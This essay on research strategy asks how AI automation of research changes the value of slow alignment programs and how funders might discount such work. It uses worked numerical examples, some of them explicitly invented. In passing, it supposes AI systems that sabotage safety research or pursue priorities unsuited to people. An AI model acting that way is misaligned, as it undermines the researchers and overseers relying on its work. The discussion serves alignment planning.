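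Review can reduce the harm without making the program more likely to succeed. If reviewers used the two months left at m = 12 to catch half of the wrong AI-dependent results, and accepted all the right ones, the chance of a wrong result that people believe would fall from 32.5% to 17.5%. The chance of a right result would stay at 42.5%, because there would be no time to correct the rejected results. Developers would also have no time to apply the theory.

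The figure could be as low as 40% even if AI systems have fairly good judgement. Suppose a result depends on four conceptual choices, such as which definition to use or which measure matters, and all four must be right. If AI systems make each choice independently and are right 80% of the time, they get all four right only about 41% of the time. If people have already made three of the choices correctly, the result is right 80% of the time, as in the last row of the table.

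## Handing unfinished programs to AI researchers

In that example, people who settle three of the four choices in advance roughly double the chance that an AI-dependent result is right. Nesov's 2025 argument for working on slow programs relies on this kind of contribution. Nesov grants that some programs could not become practical for decades if people did all the work. But once AI systems can do research, someone has to tell them what to work on, and people can only hand over a direction they have already made clear enough to describe. Even a hopelessly incomplete program can serve as the prompt. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' judgement about which problems matter.

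Nesov thinks it is worth clearing up a research program's confusions even if only months remain before transformative AI, because the better people understand the program, the better they can direct AI systems. This argument is strongest for agent foundations, since interpretability and AI control might be useful soon anyway.

The case for handing over unfinished programs is weaker for research that aims to give AI companies an alternative to their current methods. If a company sees signs that its systems are misaligned, it can switch to a safer design that is almost ready, but not to a sketch that AI systems still have to develop. Defenders of handing over sketches are probably right that even a well-developed design would need a lot of AI help to replace today's enormous models within two years, but that doesn't answer the objection if the signs of misalignment appear before that help is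 available.

### How much time today's work saves

In the earlier example with three arrival dates, a program with 30 years of work left completes only 28 of them in the ten-year case if AI speeds it up tenfold for the last two years. If extra researchers let the program make ten years of progress in the first eight years, it finishes exactly on the deadline, and its overall chance of finishing rises from 25% to 75%.

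The program would also finish if the fast period began about 12 weeks sooner. Preparing to use AI systems can therefore be worth as much as years of research. Greenblatt has guessed that, optimistically, safety researchers might get one year at three times their normal speed and one at ten times. That would add 11 years of progress, but he thinks they might lose half of that gain to delays in adopting the systems, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work.

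If people had left those first eight years of work to AI, systems working ten times as fast could have done it in 0.8 years, and systems working a hundred times as fast in about a month. One reply to Heimersheim raises this possibility as an objection to long-term research, because if AI systems quickly reinvent everything people have done, getting the automation itself working matters most.

In the first example, 0.8 years matters a great deal because the program has no time to spare. It would matter much less if the fast period lasted four years, because AI systems could then do all 30 years of work from scratch in three. Earlier human work would still make them finish sooner, but its main value would be in determining *which* 30 years of work they did.

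The 0.8-year figure also depends on AI speeding up every part of the work equally. Suppose instead that six of the program's 30 years are conceptual work that AI doesn't speed up, and that AI systems do the other 24 years of work 30 times as fast as people. People still have eight years before the fast period and can choose what to do first.

| What people do in the first eight years | Conceptual work left | Other work left | Time needed to finish |
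|---|---|---|---|
| All the conceptual work, then two years of the rest | 0 years | 22 years | 9 months |
| A mixture in the same proportions as the whole program | 4.4 years | 17.6 years | 5 years |
| Only work that AI could do later | 6 years | 16 years | 6.5 years |

People make eight years of progress in every row, but the program finishes within the two-year fast period only in the first row. A commenter on Nesov's post similarly observed that the strategy favours programs in which people can do the hard part first. This isn't always possible, because researchers often discover that a definition is wrong only when they try to prove something with it.

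Work that must be done in sequence also takes a lot of time if it is left until later. If AI systems do such work only three times as fast as people, six years of human progress on it saves two years of the fast period. At ten times the speed, it would save about seven months. Another commenter gave the example of research on ageing, which depends on measuring very slow processes. AI systems can analyse years of records quickly, but only if someone has already collected them.

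### Whether people can supply the right direction

Charbel-Raphaël agrees that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but doubts that it is *much* better. If agent foundations is the wrong direction, handing over such work might entrench bad ideas. Less but higher-quality guidance might work better, perhaps on research methods or verification instead of the theory itself.

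The experiments on measurable problems suggest this danger is real, because the agents Chen and colleagues tested stayed close to the published methods they had read about. Existing research can evidently steer AI researchers, as Nesov hopes, but could steer them just as firmly towards a mistake.

Human direction helps only if it is better than what AI systems would choose for themselves, and the evidence for this is mixed. In the TASTE test, models were worse than experienced researchers at predicting which proposals another researcher would prefer, but the researchers often disagreed at first. In the August experiment, starting from human ideas made little difference to the agents' results. But those agents had a well-studied problem and a score to improve. A program that still lacks its basic definitions offers neither, so human direction would probably help it more.

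Earlier human work could be useful even if AI systems could reproduce all of it in a month. AI systems that are not robustly aligned may choose priorities that don't suit people, and researchers who already know the subject have a better chance of noticing. Their results also provide known answers for the kind of test Bowkis and colleagues propose, and a slow program could keep some results unpublished for this purpose. If an agent independently reached the same definition as the researchers and found the same flaw in it, people would have more reason to trust its next suggestion.

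Charbel-Raphaël also suspects motivated reasoning, since researchers who have invested years in theory will welcome an argument that it still matters. The suspicion is fair, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. One test of whether researchers take the argument seriously is whether it changes what they work on. Someone who expects AI systems to finish the program should spend less time on proofs that those systems will soon find easy.

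### What to do before AI help arrives

The philosopher Toby Ord made a more general version of this point in 2014, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project about when to do different kinds of work on existential risk. Specific research done decades early may address the wrong risk, because people see distant problems poorly, or later researchers with better tools may be able to do it more easily. Ord thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later. Work that corrects a field's direction or helps it grow could be worth ten times as much if done early, because all later work benefits. These were rough guesses about timescales of decades, but AI help could create a similar difference within a few years.

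For a slow program, much of this early work is turning vague concerns into precise problems. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that most of the alignment agendas under discussion are stuck at this stage. In three of the five, researchers say explicitly that they have not found the right questions. For example, before researchers can find out whether one model can align its successor, they have to define "align" precisely enough to write down a procedure. Africa expects AI systems to perhaps double the speed of this work by suggesting formulations for people to judge, and expects no larger speedup before about September 2027.

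A good problem statement includes a description of what would count as a solution. Levine, for example, asks how long the proof search in the program FairBot must be before two copies cooperate. If researchers cannot yet be that precise, they can still write down the definitions they have tried and why each one failed. AI systems can then learn from the failures without being committed to the current favourite. Describing several rival approaches would further reduce the risk of entrenching one. The 2026 plan for Dalrymple's programme at ARIA includes a database in which AI agents would record their failed attempts as well as their successful proofs.

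How detailed a research plan should be depends on how much people already know. Resolution's agents worked from a detailed plan to formalise a known argument, but the agents in Anthropic's first experiment were looking for new methods and did best with vague directions. A plan for an open problem should therefore explain the goal, the known obstacles and how to recognise success, and let the agents choose their approach.

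People can also build ways to check answers, such as a collection of puzzles with agreed answers, like the five-and-ten problem, or a set of networks whose local learning coefficients they can calculate exactly. Africa expects better ways of checking claims about alignment to speed up conceptual and strategic work more than anything else, because they would turn some of it into ordinary technical work.

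Good checking tools may also make AI systems better at the work. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies are eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, so the agency will release its verification tools openly. If companies train on these tools, their next models should be better at using them. A theoretical research program could similarly publish a collection of conjectures with automatic checks, as long as it held some problems back to test whether the models had really improved.

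Jurkovic advises researchers to build credibility and also to prepare to oversee AI agents. For a time, agents may be very good at carrying out research but poor at managing it, and leading companies may be keen to hire human experts to supervise many of them. People without recognised credentials or good relations with those companies would be less likely to get these jobs. Wentworth expected outside researchers to keep their access to good models, and thought they should instead learn to use AI researchers productively themselves. Learning to direct agents would be useful whether or not access becomes scarce, but credentials would matter more if it does.

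### Which work can wait

Jurkovic also recommends delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little time compared with other work. One AI safety researcher suggests, as a reasonable starting assumption, that coding time halves every year. At that rate, a project that would take 12 months with today's tools would take three with the tools of two years from now. The team would still finish sooner by starting today, because it could adopt better tools along the way. But waiting would free the team for half a year or more to work on problems that AI cannot yet help with.

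The same researcher reviewed their own papers from 2024 and concluded that half had been badly timed. One had tested attacks and defences on models that were soon out of date, and the researcher could have done the work much more efficiently in 2026, with more relevant results. The researcher now recommends writing down, before any big project, why it has to happen this year instead of in two years with a quarter of the engineering time.

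Some engineering passes this test, because researchers may need an experiment now to find out whether a concept makes sense, and those who never run experiments will be worse at supervising agents that do. Jurkovic notes that the advice to delay engineering can conflict with the advice to build credibility, since a working system may impress the people who assign AI labour more than a list of definitions would.

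Delay is also risky because nobody knows exactly when AI will be able to do a given task. In March 2026, Africa expected AI systems to do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within six to twelve months. In September, OpenAI's agents still needed human help with many of their longer tasks. Africa also tentatively expected AI to automate well-defined mathematics six to twelve months later than machine learning experiments, but OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in October. A program planned around either forecast would have needed to change course within the year.

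The deadline is just as uncertain. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work earlier because they don't know when they will have to face a risk. If transformative AI arrives sooner than they expect, they will have no time left to do the work they put off. This is a reason not to delay work needed to use the first AI researchers safely, even if those researchers could eventually do it better. Proofs of minor lemmas can wait, because a program loses little if they never get done.

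### Adjusting a discount for lateness

The reply to Heimersheim suggests discounting a program's value about threefold in futures where transformative AI arrives soon, and Charbel-Raphaël suggests about tenfold. A funder who ignored AI help might give the program no credit at all for those futures.

The choice between these figures matters much more to some funders than to others. Suppose, for simplicity, that transformative AI will arrive either soon or late. The table shows what a piece of research is worth today, as a percentage of its value if the funder were certain that AI would arrive late.

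| Chance of an early arrival | Worth a third as much if early | Worth a tenth as much if early | Worth nothing if early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 46% | 40% |
| 90% | 40% | 19% | 10% |

Whether the discount is threefold or tenfold matters little to a funder who puts the chance of an early arrival at 30%. At 90%, the research is worth about twice as much with the threefold discount as with the tenfold one, and four times as much as it would be to a funder who ignored AI help.

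The right discount varies by program. A funder can estimate it from three quantities, assuming transformative AI arrives early: the chance that the program is finished with AI help, the chance that the result is right, and the share of today's work that AI systems could not quickly have done themselves. Multiplying them gives the program's rough value relative to its value if transformative AI arrives late, where all three are assumed to be 100%. The numbers below are invented.

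| Work to fund now | Finishes in time | Result is right | AI could not quickly redo | Value if early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving precise conjectures | 60% | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Writing conjectures and checks for the same program | 60% | 90% | 70% | 38% |
| Looking for definitions in a program that has none | 20% | 50% | 90% | 9% |

In this example, the discount is nearly twentyfold for the proofs, less than threefold for the conjectures and checks, and about elevenfold for the definitions. The proofs are discounted most because AI systems could soon supply them. The search for definitions needs people most, but its discount is still large because AI is less likely to finish that program correctly. Discounts for the two kinds of work within the first program differ by a factor of seven, so a funder should discount particular pieces of work instead of whole programs.

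The funder also has to compare the discounted value with the alternatives. Charbel-Raphaël points out that time spent on deep theory is time not spent on monitoring current systems or on governance. If the deadline is late, a grant for theory might do five times as much good as a grant for monitoring. If the deadline is early and monitoring is just as valuable as before, theory is still the better grant after a threefold discount, but not after a tenfold one. Monitoring may well be more valuable with an early deadline, though. The reply to Heimersheim makes a similar point about easily set up methods for stopping AI systems from sabotaging research.

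*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that long-term research, however unlikely it is to finish, is the better choice if nothing people could do in the near term would reduce the risk. The logic is sound, but the essay's writer does not believe the premise, and a commenter adds that nobody could be confident of it because people have hardly tried any near-term approaches. The argument still has some force for a funder who thinks the best near-term projects already have enough money, since the relevant comparison is with the next project the funder could support.

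Unlike researchers, who cannot save this year's working hours, funders can save money for later. Forethought concludes that, for reducing the risk of an AI takeover, direct work probably matters most if AI research becomes fully automated near the early end of a two-to-ten-year range, and funding matters most near the late end. This is partly because later automation probably means a slower takeoff, with more time to hire AI workers. A funder could therefore pay a few people now to state a program's problems and build its checks, and save the rest of its money for AI labour, if companies will sell it. This plan is poor if full automation comes very early. If it comes by the end of 2027, Forethought expects that the AI safety community probably won't have managed to spend most of its money effectively by then.
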